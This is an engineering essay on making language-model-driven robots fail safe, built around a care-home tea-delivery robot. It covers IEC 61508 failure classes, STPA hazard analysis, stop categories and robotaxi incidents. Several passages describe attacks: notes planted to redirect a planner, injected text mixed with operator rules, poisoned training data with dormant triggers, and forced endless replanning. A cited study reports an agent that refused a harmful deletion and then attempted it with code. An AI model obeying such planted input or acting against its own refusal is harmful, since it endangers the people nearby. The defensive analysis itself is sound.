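# Designing embodied AI agents so that corrupted reasoning fails safe

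## How a robot's reasoning can fail, and what failing safe means

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a robot, vehicle or other machine. In the 2020s engineers began putting large language models in charge of such machines, because a language model can turn an ordinary request into a sequence of steps that nobody programmed in advance. The machine's movements then depend on text and images that may be wrong. An attacker may have planted them, a sensor may have misread the scene, or the model may have lost track of what it has already done. Any such attack, false input or fault is a disruption. Reasoning is corrupted when a disruption alters its content or inputs so that it no longer serves the authorised task in the real scene.

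Functional safety, a much older engineering discipline, deals with protections that have to work correctly for equipment to be safe, and with what the equipment does when they don't. Engineers apply it to emergency shutdown in chemical plants, railway signalling and the interlocks on machine guards. Its base standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. Most of its vocabulary carries over to a robot with a language model inside, though a few terms need adapting.

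### One command, from microphone to motors

For example, a wheeled robot with one arm might carry hot drinks around a care home at 1.0 m/s. A carer tells it, "Take this tea to Mrs Hall in the lounge."

Sensing comes first. A microphone picks up the request, and speech recognition turns it into text. Cameras capture the counter, the cup and the corridor, while encoders in the wheels and joints measure the robot's own position. These measurements are always partial. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain. For example, a full cup and a half-full one may look the same from the side.

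The text and images go to the planner, the language model that turns an instruction and observations into steps. The planner may also use memory, such as a note that Mrs Hall sits by the window. Some models write a reasoning chain before they act, and their actions then depend on that text. The planner outputs a plan: grasp the cup by the handle, drive to the lounge, put the cup on the side table, let go.

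The robot then has to turn "grasp the cup by the handle" into movement. In one design, the planner picks from a library of skills, which are routines engineers built or trained beforehand. In another, a vision-language-action model (VLA) maps the camera images and the instruction straight to motor commands. A VLA can carry out single steps under a planner or replace the planner, in which case there may be no plan text to inspect. Beneath the skills or the VLA, the motion controller computes wheel speeds and joint torques and keeps correcting them from feedback. The motors move, the scene changes, and the sensors measure it again.

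These layers run at different speeds. Gao and colleagues note that a well-chosen target can go out of date before the robot acts on it, because people and objects keep moving while the computer works. If the planner takes three seconds to revise a plan, a robot moving at one metre per second travels three metres on the old one.

*SafeMind* (2025), which combines a hazard benchmark for embodied agents with an agent design, compresses most of this into one expression:

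α = Φ_A( Φ_P( Φ_T(u), Φ_E(i) ), i )

Here u is the instruction and i is the camera image. Φ_T extracts the goal from the instruction, and Φ_E estimates the state of the scene from the image. Φ_P combines the two into a plan, and Φ_A turns the plan into α, a sequence of elementary actions. An error in an inner function carries through to the functions outside it. The agent also uses the image twice, to interpret the scene and to turn the plan into actions, so a misleading image can spoil the execution of a sound plan.

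The expression describes a single pass. A real robot repeats the pass as new images arrive, so it may catch an earlier error or compound it. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) think compounded errors explain many failures. They argue that perception, planning and control modules rarely pass their uncertainty on to each other, so an agent often continues when it should slow down or look again.

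### Where corruption gets in

Corruption can enter the drinks robot at six points, and each produces its own kind of mistake.

| Entry point | What normally passes through it | The drinks round when it is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The carer's request and the operator's standing rules | The robot takes the tea to a resident who must not have hot drinks |
| Camera | Images of the corridor, the people and the cup | A hand resting on the table registers as clear surface |
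| Microphone | Speech for transcription | Dialogue from the lounge television becomes a request |
| Memory | Notes on rooms, residents and earlier deliveries | An old note puts the side table where a wheelchair now stands |
| Reasoning chain | Working text that conditions the later steps | The text records the tea as cold, and later steps treat it as harmless |
| Plan text | Steps on their way to the skills or the VLA | "Let go" arrives before "put the cup on the table" |

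The agent generates its reasoning chain and plan text internally, so a filter on incoming requests doesn't check them. The outer entry points also aren't isolated from one another. As Ma and colleagues explain, language models don't strictly separate the operator's rules from text that comes in later from users or surroundings, and embodied agents inherit the problem. A standing rule about hot drinks and a note scribbled on the tray end up in the same input. Some corruption predates the delivery, since poisoned training data can plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular cue appears.

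None of this requires an attacker. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models a few file-handling tools and four short tasks, including the harmless one of calculating an average profit from a spreadsheet. In one run, the agent found the right answer early but kept repeating the calculation until it reached the turn limit. In another, an agent asked to delete a patient's record for fun refused in writing, read the database several times, and then tried to delete the record with code. The study used software agents, only four tasks, and models that are now old (including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so it doesn't show how often this happens today. But it does show two kinds of failure that are important to distinguish in a robot. The first agent stalled, meaning it stopped making progress. The second attempted the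 harmful action it had refused, which is a good reason not to count a refusal as evidence that a machine is safe.

An agent can also go wrong when its inputs are genuine. *SafeMind* contains 750 pairs of images, each with a harmless-sounding instruction that is safe to follow in the first scene but hazardous in the second, such as "turn on the microwave" when a cat is inside. An agent that overlooks the cat has made an ordinary perception error, but the harm is the same as if its inputs had been falsified.

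### Faults, failures and the safe state

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of IEC 61508, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. When a robot delivers hot tea, the tea and the moving robot are both hazards even if the delivery succeeds, so a hazard doesn't imply that anything has failed. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

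A failure occurs when a unit loses its ability to perform a required function, according to the IEC 61508 definition given in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates*. A fault is the condition behind the failure, and it can go unnoticed for years. In software, the bug is the fault, and the failure occurs when input data activate it, according to a note reproduced in *Random Failure* in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon. One failure can have several possible faults behind it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and the missed grasp alone isn't enough to tell which.

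A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which safety has been achieved, and IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Equipment in a safe state can therefore still carry some risk, and it can be moving. IEC also notes that in some situations a safe state lasts only while something keeps controlling the equipment, which matters more for robots than for most machines. For example, when the drinks robot stands still with a full cup in its gripper, the arm and gripper need power to keep the cup level. A stall is benign only if the robot is in a safe state when it stalls. Stopping can be safe or hazardous depending on the physical situation, as Ma and colleagues point out about actions in general.

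A safety function is meant to protect against a specific hazardous event by bringing a system to a safe state or keeping it there. IEC's basic guide to the standard (2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. In the care home, the equivalent function would stop the robot's wheels when a person comes too close. Functional safety covers only protections that have to respond to something. It includes a temperature sensor that switches off an overheating motor but not heat-resistant insulation, although both guard against the same hazard. A lid on the teacup is likewise outside functional safety, and IEC's guide puts such inherent protection ahead of added functions.

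Failures can be safe or dangerous, and detected or undetected. A safe failure leads to or keeps a safe state, while a dangerous failure can cause harm or disable a protection. A failure is detected if the system's own checks catch it in time to respond, and undetected otherwise. IEC 61508 applies these classes to the protective system, and applying them to a planner is a natural extension.

| Class | In the protective stop | In the reasoning |
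|---|---|---|
| Safe, detected | The laser scanner loses power, its output drops to "stop", and the robot brakes and logs a fault | The planner times out while the robot is parked with an empty gripper, and the robot calls a carer |
| Safe, undetected | A smear on the scanner window makes the robot halt for people who aren't there, and no check flags it | The planner rewrites the same plan at the counter, cup not yet in hand, without raising an alarm |
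| Dangerous, detected | The scanner's reading freezes at "clear", and a self-test catches it and brakes | A plan would put the tea on a blanket, and a check rejects it before the arm moves |
| Dangerous, undetected | The relay that cuts motor power welds shut, and nobody knows until someone steps out in front | The reasoning chain records the tea as cold, and the robot hands it to a resident who cannot grip it |

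The definition of a safe failure has narrowed. In the 1998 edition, a failure was safe if it had no potential to put the protective system in a dangerous state. *Safe vs Dangerous*, a functional-safety engineer's post on chipmaker Analog Devices' site, explains that since 2010 a failure normally counts as safe only if it trips the system into a safe state or makes a trip more likely. Failures with no direct effect on the safety function, and failures of parts that play no role in it, now have their own categories. A dead status lamp on the drinks robot used to be a safe failure but is now classed as neither safe nor dangerous. The classification also depends on what the safety function is for. If a scanner reads distances 5 cm too short, the robot stops early, which is safe, but reading them 5 cm too long is dangerous.

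Designers also describe whole components by the way they fail. A fail-safe component goes to a safe state when it fails. A fail-silent one stops producing output, so the rest of the system receives nothing instead of something wrong. A fail-operational one keeps performing its function after a failure, perhaps in a reduced form. On the drinks robot, the wheels can be fail-safe, since brakes that need power to stay open will close when the power fails. The gripper probably has to be fail-operational while it holds a hot cup. IEC 61508 does not explicitly use the concept of fail safe, but the IEC accepts designs based on it if they meet the standard's requirements.

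Fail-silent behaviour is hard to achieve in a planner, though it seems the obvious choice, because the planner or something monitoring it must recognise the failure. Yu and colleagues observe that failing agents often drift or retry without progress while still producing output, rather than crashing or making syntax errors. A corrupted planner can send the motion controller a stream of well-formed, executable steps.

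### What the safe failure fraction measures

For hardware, engineers put numbers on the four classes. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of a part's failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected:

SFF = (safe + dangerous detected) / (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

Each term is a failure rate, usually in failures per billion hours. If a part of the protective stop has 500 safe, 300 dangerous detected and 200 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, then SFF = (500 + 300) / (500 + 300 + 200) = 800 / 1,000 = 80%.

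The remaining 200 failures per billion hours are dangerous and undetected. That rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure every five million hours, which is about 570 years of continuous running for a single robot. A fleet of a thousand robots running around the clock would have one or two a year. The 80% is also higher than the share of dangerous failures that the part's self-checks catch. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, calls that share diagnostic coverage, and for this part it is 300 / 500, or 60%.

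The 80% figure does not establish a safety integrity level (SIL), which the standard assigns to a complete safety function on a four-step scale, with SIL 4 the most demanding. To reach a given level, the hardware has to pass two separate tests.

One is the rate of dangerous failure. For a function that has to act more than once a year, as a stop in a busy corridor does, Rausand's slides put SIL 2 between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Our part's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ falls inside that band, but the rates of all the parts the function needs, from sensor to brake, count toward the same limit. Five parts with this rate in series would total 10⁻⁶, the top of the band.

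The other test caps the SIL according to the part's SFF, redundancy and complexity. With an SFF between 60% and 90% and no redundancy, a simple part can support at most SIL 2 and a complex one at most SIL 1. Adding enough redundancy to survive one fault raises each cap by one level. So if our part contains a microprocessor and has no redundancy, it can support at most SIL 1, whatever its failure rate.

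A designer can also inflate the fraction by adding circuitry that has nothing to do with stopping the robot and counting its harmless failures as safe. If that circuitry has 1,000 such failures per billion hours, the SFF rises to 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%, and the cap for a complex part rises to SIL 2, even though the part is as dangerous as before. According to Analog Devices, IEC created the "no effect" category in 2010 to prevent such calculations.

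### Random and systematic failures

All of this arithmetic concerns random hardware failures, such as worn relay contacts and cracked solder joints, which occur across thousands of identical parts at a rate engineers can estimate. IEC 61508 separately treats systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. Replacing a worn relay with a new one of the same type fixes the problem, but replacing a robot that has a systematic failure with another of the same type does not, because the new robot has the same weakness.

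The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, lists several triggers of systematic faults, including particular combinations of inputs, environmental conditions, incorrect or incomplete sensor inputs, and operators' data entry errors. The article is based on a 1993 draft of the standard, but its list is still close to the ways corruption can enter a robot's reasoning.

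Corrupted reasoning is a systematic failure, meaning that it results from how the model was designed and trained. A model's weights don't wear out. If a note on a tray can redirect one robot's planner, it can probably redirect every robot that runs the same model, and replacing the computer doesn't remove the weakness. The fault is the model's susceptibility, and the note is the input that activates it.

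There is a reasonable objection. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so "deterministic" seems the wrong word for their errors. Yu and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute agent failures to probabilistic deviations in reasoning, as distinct from hardware faults or explicit logic errors. I̶t̶

 has some force against the wording, and less against the classification. They saw their loops with the sampling temperature at zero, a setting meant to take most of the chance out of the output, so random word choice is unlikely to be the main cause there. Even where sampling does matter, the failure rate follows what the robot encounters. It might be close to nil over a thousand ordinary rounds and close to certain once the wrong note is on the tray. A figure in failures per hour can't express that, least of all when an attacker picks the hour. One real exception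 exists: a memory error that flips bits in the stored weights is a random hardware failure, even if the result looks like bad reasoning.

IEC accepts that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, so its standard sets requirements for how people specify, build and check a system to control them. Under this classification, a planner has no safe failure fraction in the standard's sense. Researchers can measure the share of disrupted runs that end harmlessly, but it depends on which disruptions they chose. Redundancy also loses much of its value. A second relay helps because two relays seldom wear out in the same hour, but a second copy of the planner can be misled by the same note as the first. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats both a component and the protection meant to catch its failure.

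The definitions cover deliberate attacks better than the standard's requirements do. IEC's 2004 guide places precautions against unauthorised persons outside IEC 61508. The third edition, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, changes this only slightly. According to its published scope, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) requires developers to address security in the hazard and risk analysis and refers them to separate security standards for the rest.

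The most direct official treatment of AI is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It explains that the usual measures against systematic failure need extending because a learned function's behaviour comes more from data than from a specification. It also classifies AI by its role. At usage level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, while at level D it is segregated and controlled well enough that it cannot affect the safety function at all. Some AI cannot be covered by existing standards and additional methods, and this may well include large language models. For such AI, according to the report, no adequate approach was known at any level except D. Keeping the planner's wiring out of the stop circuit is not enough to reach level D, because a corrupted planner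 that keeps steering towards people still changes how often the safety system has to act, and the report gives that kind of effect as an example of level C.

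## Choosing the safe state

Before building a protection against a corrupted planner, a designer has to decide what the robot should do when the protection acts. Stopping is right for most of the drinks round, such as when the robot is in an empty corridor. But for a few seconds near the end, the arm carries a cup of hot tea above Mrs Hall's lap on its way to the side table. That phase needs a different safe state, because if the robot freezes there, a nudge from her elbow could spill the tea and scald her.

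Factory engineers have the same problem. In *Physical AI Safety* (2026), Gill-Lakhowal notes that a machine can halt halfway through a physical action, and that the half-finished action may bring risks of its own. Gill-Lakhowal wants engineers to approve in advance the ways a machine can exit an action, and to treat withdrawn permission separately from a fault or a hazard. If a carer cancels the delivery, nothing is wrong with the robot, so the planner can put the cup down properly. But the robot may have to put the cup down without the planner's help if the planner is corrupt.

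Even a phase that lasts a few seconds should have its own safe exit. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Suppose a drinks round takes 250 seconds and the cup is above the resident for five of them, or 2% of the round. If mistakes were spread evenly, about two of the 100 would happen in that phase. The number is probably higher, because handing over a cup is harder than moving along a corridor and an attacker can choose when to act.

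### Finding the hazardous commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding when a command is hazardous. It covers inadequate control as well as broken parts, which suits a planner because the plan can be wrong even when the computer works correctly. In teaching slides from MIT, Thomas (2020) divides the analysis into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out how each one could occur.

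In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to a loss. "Gripper failure" doesn't qualify, because it is only a possible cause. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since it leaves open what the unsafe condition is. Three hazards cover most of the drinks round:

- H-1: The robot holds a hot drink where a spill would land on a person.
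- H-2: The robot strikes or pushes a person.
- H-3: The robot blocks a route that people need.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so H-1 becomes a rule that the robot must not hold a hot drink where a spill would land on someone. A constraint can also take an if-then form for when the hazard already exists, such as "if the drink is above a person, the robot must move it clear." Safe states mostly come from these if-then constraints.

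The analyst next maps the control structure. On the drinks robot, the carer instructs the planner, which sends steps to the motion controller, which drives the wheels, arm and gripper. Measurements travel back up the same chain. Each controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of what it controls. Corrupted reasoning gives the planner a false process model, for example one in which the tea is cold. A hazard counts regardless of its cause, so the analyst doesn't have to determine whether a note, a smeared lens or an attacker caused the error.

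An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and in worst-case surroundings. A controller can fail to give a needed command, or give one that it should not. It can also give the right command too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an airliner needs its automatic wheel brakes after touchdown, but the same command during take-off could send it off the runway.

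| Command | Not given | Wrongly given | Mistimed or out of order | Ended too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all movement | A resident steps out and the wheels keep turning (H-2) | The arm halts with the cup above Mrs Hall's lap (H-1) | The wheels stop only after they reach her foot (H-2) | The robot stays parked across a fire exit (H-3) |
| Open the gripper | The robot backs away still gripping the cup and drags it off the table (H-1) | The gripper opens above her lap (H-1) | The gripper opens before the cup touches the table (H-1) | The fingers stop half open, catch the handle and tip the cup (H-1) |
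| Pull the arm back | The cup stays above her after a fault (H-1) | The arm pulls back while she is holding the cup (H-1) | The arm swings back before her hand is out of the way (H-2) | The arm halts with the cup over her knees (H-1) |
| Call a carer | The robot stalls across a fire exit and nobody knows (H-3) | None of the three hazards, though it wastes a carer's time | The call goes out after the cup has hung over her for ten minutes (H-1) | The robot cancels the call before anyone has moved it from the exit (H-3) |

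The command to stop has an entry in every column of the table, so the designer has to analyse it like any other command. A safeguard doesn't remove an entry, because Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method, in which the safeguard may not work. A lid on the cup makes a scald less likely, but the entry for the arm halting above the lap stays in the table.

The remaining step is to work out what could cause that halt. The planner might time out mid-reach, an attacker might provoke a stop on purpose, or a gate (a check that must approve each step before it runs) might reject a bad step just after the arm has swung out. In that last case, the gate has worked as its designers intended but the tea is still above Mrs Hall's lap, so a more reliable stop wouldn't help.

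A better fix is to remove the phase. If the robot approaches the table from the side away from the chair, the cup never passes over anyone. Where the room doesn't allow that, the motion controller can store the arm's path on the way out and retrace it without the planner. The path was clear a few seconds earlier, so it probably still is. Mrs Hall may have leaned forward, though, so the arm should move slowly and stop on contact.

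A full analysis has many more rows, and engineers have begun to draft them with language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty, as in the "call a carer" row above. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The paper also reports that, without explicit guardrails, such tools can go wrong, for example by citing standards that don't exist or writing constraints too vague to test. If the same model drafts the table and plans the robot's deliveries, it may also miss the same hazards in both.

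### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The motor maker JVL reproduces them in a manual:

- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

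A higher number doesn't mean a safer stop, or a less safe one. The right category depends on what the machine needs power for.

Category 0 relies on the least equipment, so it suits faults in the control system. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, uses it when an arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related parts of its control system have a fault. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as possible, but the arm can leave its programmed path. Some machines also coast after losing power, and Schneider Electric warns people to keep out of the area until the machines have stopped moving.

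Category 1 is right when a machine needs power to stop well but not to stay stopped. The drinks robot's wheels are a good example. When the robot brakes, the surface of the tea tilts, and in a steady stop it rises at the front of the cup by roughly

rise = cup radius × deceleration / g

where g is 9.81 m/s². In a cup with a radius of 4 cm, braking at 5 m/s² raises the tea by about 2 cm, while braking at 1 m/s² raises it by 0.4 cm. If the tea is 1 cm below the rim, the hard stop spills it and the gentle one probably doesn't, even allowing for some sloshing. The gentle stop needs five times the distance, so it is only available if the robot starts braking early enough.

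A controlled stop also depends on the equipment that carries it out. Schneider Electric describes the controlled part of a category 1 stop as not safety-relevant in its own products, so a designer using them should presumably rely only on the power cut that follows. But corrupted reasoning usually leaves the motion controller intact, so the wheels can still brake smoothly, provided the planner can't send new commands during the stop.

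Category 2 is for machines that need power to stay still, such as an arm keeping a cup level. But the machine can move again if a stray command gets through, and it can't hold its position once the battery runs out.

Category 2 also can't serve as the emergency stop. The standard, as JVL summarises it, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, and to override every other function in every mode. So if a carer hits the red button while the cup is in the air, a gripper that needs power to stay closed may drop it. Springs that hold the gripper closed and brakes that lock the arm's joints would prevent this, but would leave the cup above the lap if it was there when the carer pressed the button. The rule covers actuators that can cause a hazardous situation, so it may allow cutting power to the wheels but not to the gripper, if the risk assessment supports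 it.

Applied to the drinks round, these choices look like this:

| Phase | Effect of cutting all power at once | Better response to corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parked at the counter, gripper empty | Nothing harmful | Cut the power and call a carer (category 0) |
| Driving with the cup | The wheels brake hard and the tea may spill | Brake gently, then cut power to the wheels (category 1) but keep it on the arm and gripper (category 2) |
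| Cup above the resident | The cup hangs there or drops | Retrace the arm's path, then hold the cup clear of her (category 2) |
| Cup on the table, gripper still closed | She may tug at a cup that the gripper won't release | Open the gripper once a force reading confirms that the table carries the weight, pull the arm back, then cut the power (category 1) |
| Crossing a fire exit | The robot blocks the exit | Roll clear slowly if the protective scanner shows free space, then stop as when driving |

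### Machines that fall when they stop

Unlike a wheeled robot, a two-legged one can't stay upright without power. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics describes how it dealt with this in Digit, its humanoid warehouse robot. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot would fall if it had trouble communicating with the controller.

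Agility then put a safety controller on board to intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. The company added a category 1 stop, which also acts when communication fails. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that this stop keeps the actuators powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Agility still didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

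In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the robot's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it moving out of the way of someone coming towards it, standing still while someone passes, and dropping to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Kneeling makes sense as a safe state because a low robot has less far to fall and can probably lose power without toppling. But getting down takes time and working balance control, so the robot has to start while it still has both.

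The public evidence is mostly Agility's own statements and a promotional video. They show what the company designed the robot to do, but not how often it misses a person or falls on the way down. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. Standards for walking robots are still in preparation. Digit 5 also uses AI to detect people, so a detection error could lead to the wrong response or none.

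A drone has even fewer options. If a multirotor loses power at a height of 20 m, it hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering works only until the battery runs low. Landing on the spot needs clear ground underneath, and flying home needs navigation, which may have failed. A designer might therefore choose a short hover followed by a slow descent, and plan routes mostly over clear ground.

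### When driverless cars pulled over or waited

A car can stop without falling over, but stopping may be dangerous depending on what is around it. Driverless cars therefore have fallbacks such as pulling over or asking a remote operator for help. Both fallbacks have gone wrong in San Francisco, and no language model was at fault in either case.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over instead of staying where it was. The car dragged her about 6 m. She was injured but survived.

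General Motors commissioned an analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Before the first collision, the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. After hitting her, the robotaxi failed to locate her, misjudged which part of it had struck her and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

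In STPA terms, the software wrongly gave the command to pull over because its process model was false. Pulling over may be sensible after a sideswipe in moving traffic, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. The software chose its response using the same picture of the scene that had just gone wrong, so one error created the need for a fallback and led the software to choose the wrong one. Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023, which NHTSA says covered 950 vehicles. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits two weeks earlier. According to Cruise, the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the second movement at a meeting the morning after the crash.

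The case suggests that after any contact with a person, the drinks robot should stay still unless there is good evidence that moving is safe. Staying still can also hurt someone, for instance if the arm has trapped a hand against the table, so the arm's joints should give way when someone pushes them.

The other San Francisco case involved Waymo, whose cars did stop and wait. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them, so some cars waited for a reply in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull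 over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car's request was reasonable by itself, but the design didn't allow for so many at once. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the operator treats each car as independent.

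Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also lets them cross some junctions without the confirmation Waymo used to require. Outsiders will find this trade-off difficult to judge because Waymo published the number of crossings but not the number of requests for confirmation. A car waiting in a jam is also a bigger problem in some emergencies than in others. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

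A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis halted. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, according to AP. Cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars. One passenger told Chinese media that a screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger was able to open the door and got out without help.

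### A ladder of fallbacks

The drinks robot needs several fallbacks and a condition for using each one. The planner shouldn't choose among them, since its understanding of the scene may be wrong. A simple program can choose instead, using measurements the planner can't alter, such as joint angles, grip force, and readings from the contact sensors and protective scanner.

1. Slow down if a check has raised doubts about the plan but the scanner shows a clear path. At 0.2 m/s, the robot travels 0.6 m during a three-second planning delay, compared with 3 m at full speed. That may be enough time to clear up the doubt without abandoning the delivery.
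2. Hold if the doubt remains, the cup isn't above anyone and the robot isn't blocking a route. The wheels stop, and the arm and gripper keep their power. A timer starts, because the battery limits how long the hold can last.
3. Set the load down if the timer is running out and there is a surface that the robot can confirm without the planner. A tray on the robot's own base is better than a table, because the motion controller always knows where it is. The gripper opens only when a force reading shows that the tray is carrying the cup.
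4. Withdraw if the robot's position is itself the hazard, its way out is clear and it has touched nobody. It retraces the arm's path or rolls out of the exit, slowly in either case.
5. Call a person whenever the robot can't resume the task by itself, and immediately if it has touched someone or has no other safe option. The robot should make the call while it holds or withdraws, so that help is already on the way.

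The robot skips any rung whose condition isn't met. If the cup is above Mrs Hall, the robot can't hold its position, so it withdraws the arm and then puts the cup on its tray. If the arm has touched her while the cup is above her, the robot can't withdraw either. It can only keep the cup level, sound an alarm and wait. Reordering the rungs wouldn't make that a good outcome, which is another reason to plan the approach so that the cup never passes over her.

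A robot that waits for a person must also stay safe when several robots need help at once. Suppose a care home has six robots and two carers on the night shift, and a shared fault stops all six. If each robot takes a carer five minutes, the last two wait ten minutes for help, or longer if a resident needs help first. A robot whose battery can keep a cup level for only eight minutes should therefore put the cup on its tray as soon as it can instead of waiting for a carer.

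## Disruptions that stop the robot

Four kinds of disruption typically end in a stall. The planner's text can be so malformed that the next program rejects it. The output can arrive late or not at all. A VLA can respond to an instruction with no movement. A model can also halt because of a false alarm. In all four cases, a carer across the lounge during the drinks round might see only a robot standing still with a cup of tea. The cases differ in where the arm is when the robot stops, whether anyone finds out, and how easily someone can cause the stall on purpose.

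### Plans that the parser rejects

A planner usually outputs its plan as structured text, with named fields such as an action and a target for each step. A parser reads the text, and a schema validator checks whether the required fields are present. If one is missing, the robot has no plan to carry out.

In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) ran 150 simulated episodes of one task, in which a robot arm picks up a red block and places it in a marked zone. The language model Llama-3 planned half of the episodes, and a scripted planner, which calculates its steps from the block's true position, planned the other half. Each episode was paired with one that used the other planner but had the same starting position, fault and random seed. The faults were outdated position readings, a slipping grip, targets beyond the arm's reach, and corrupted plan text.

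Excluding episodes with corrupted text, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60 episodes (55%), and the two planners had the same outcome in every pair. Ten of each planner's 60 episodes had no faults. In the 50 with only physical faults, each planner succeeded in 23 (46%), which is unsurprising because neither had a routine for picking up a dropped block.

When the plan text was corrupted, the scripted planner succeeded in all 15 episodes and the language model succeeded in none. Each time the language model failed, the schema check had rejected the text and returned an empty plan, so the arm never moved. The simulator's safety monitor recorded no incidents in these episodes.

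The gap between 0% and 100% is weak evidence about which planner is more robust. The scripted planner passes its steps as program objects, not as the text that Joy corrupted, so this fault couldn't affect it. The experiment also covered only one task, one language model and five runs per planner at each fault setting. At the mildest setting, Joy's formula gives a 46% chance of corrupting the plan, yet all five runs failed. By that formula, the chance of five failures is 0.464⁵, or about 2%, so corruption probably occurred more often than the formula implies. The experiment is better evidence for the sequence of events than for any failure rate.

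The sequence was harmless partly because Alpha plans once, before the arm moves. A planner that revises its plan during a delivery could produce unreadable text while the cup is above Mrs Hall's lap, where stopping can itself cause injury. The robot also needs a rule for what to do after it rejects a plan. If it asks for another, it may get more unreadable text. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots with language models, lists endless replanning as an attack that blocks the task and may use up the operator's cloud credits. A simple remedy is to call a carer after, say, three failed attempts.

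### Output that arrives late

Late output doesn't always stop a robot. VLAs usually send movements in short sequences called chunks. In synchronous execution, the robot carries out part of a chunk and then holds its position until the next one arrives. In asynchronous execution, it keeps carrying out movements from the previous chunk while the model computes the next one.

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) compared the two modes by adding delays of up to 250 milliseconds to three recent VLAs, mostly in simulation and without an attacker. One of the VLAs, π0.5, had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s. In synchronous mode, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. When it had to pick a bowl off a moving cabinet, the rate fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target barely moved, even 200 milliseconds lowered the rate by only a few percentage points.

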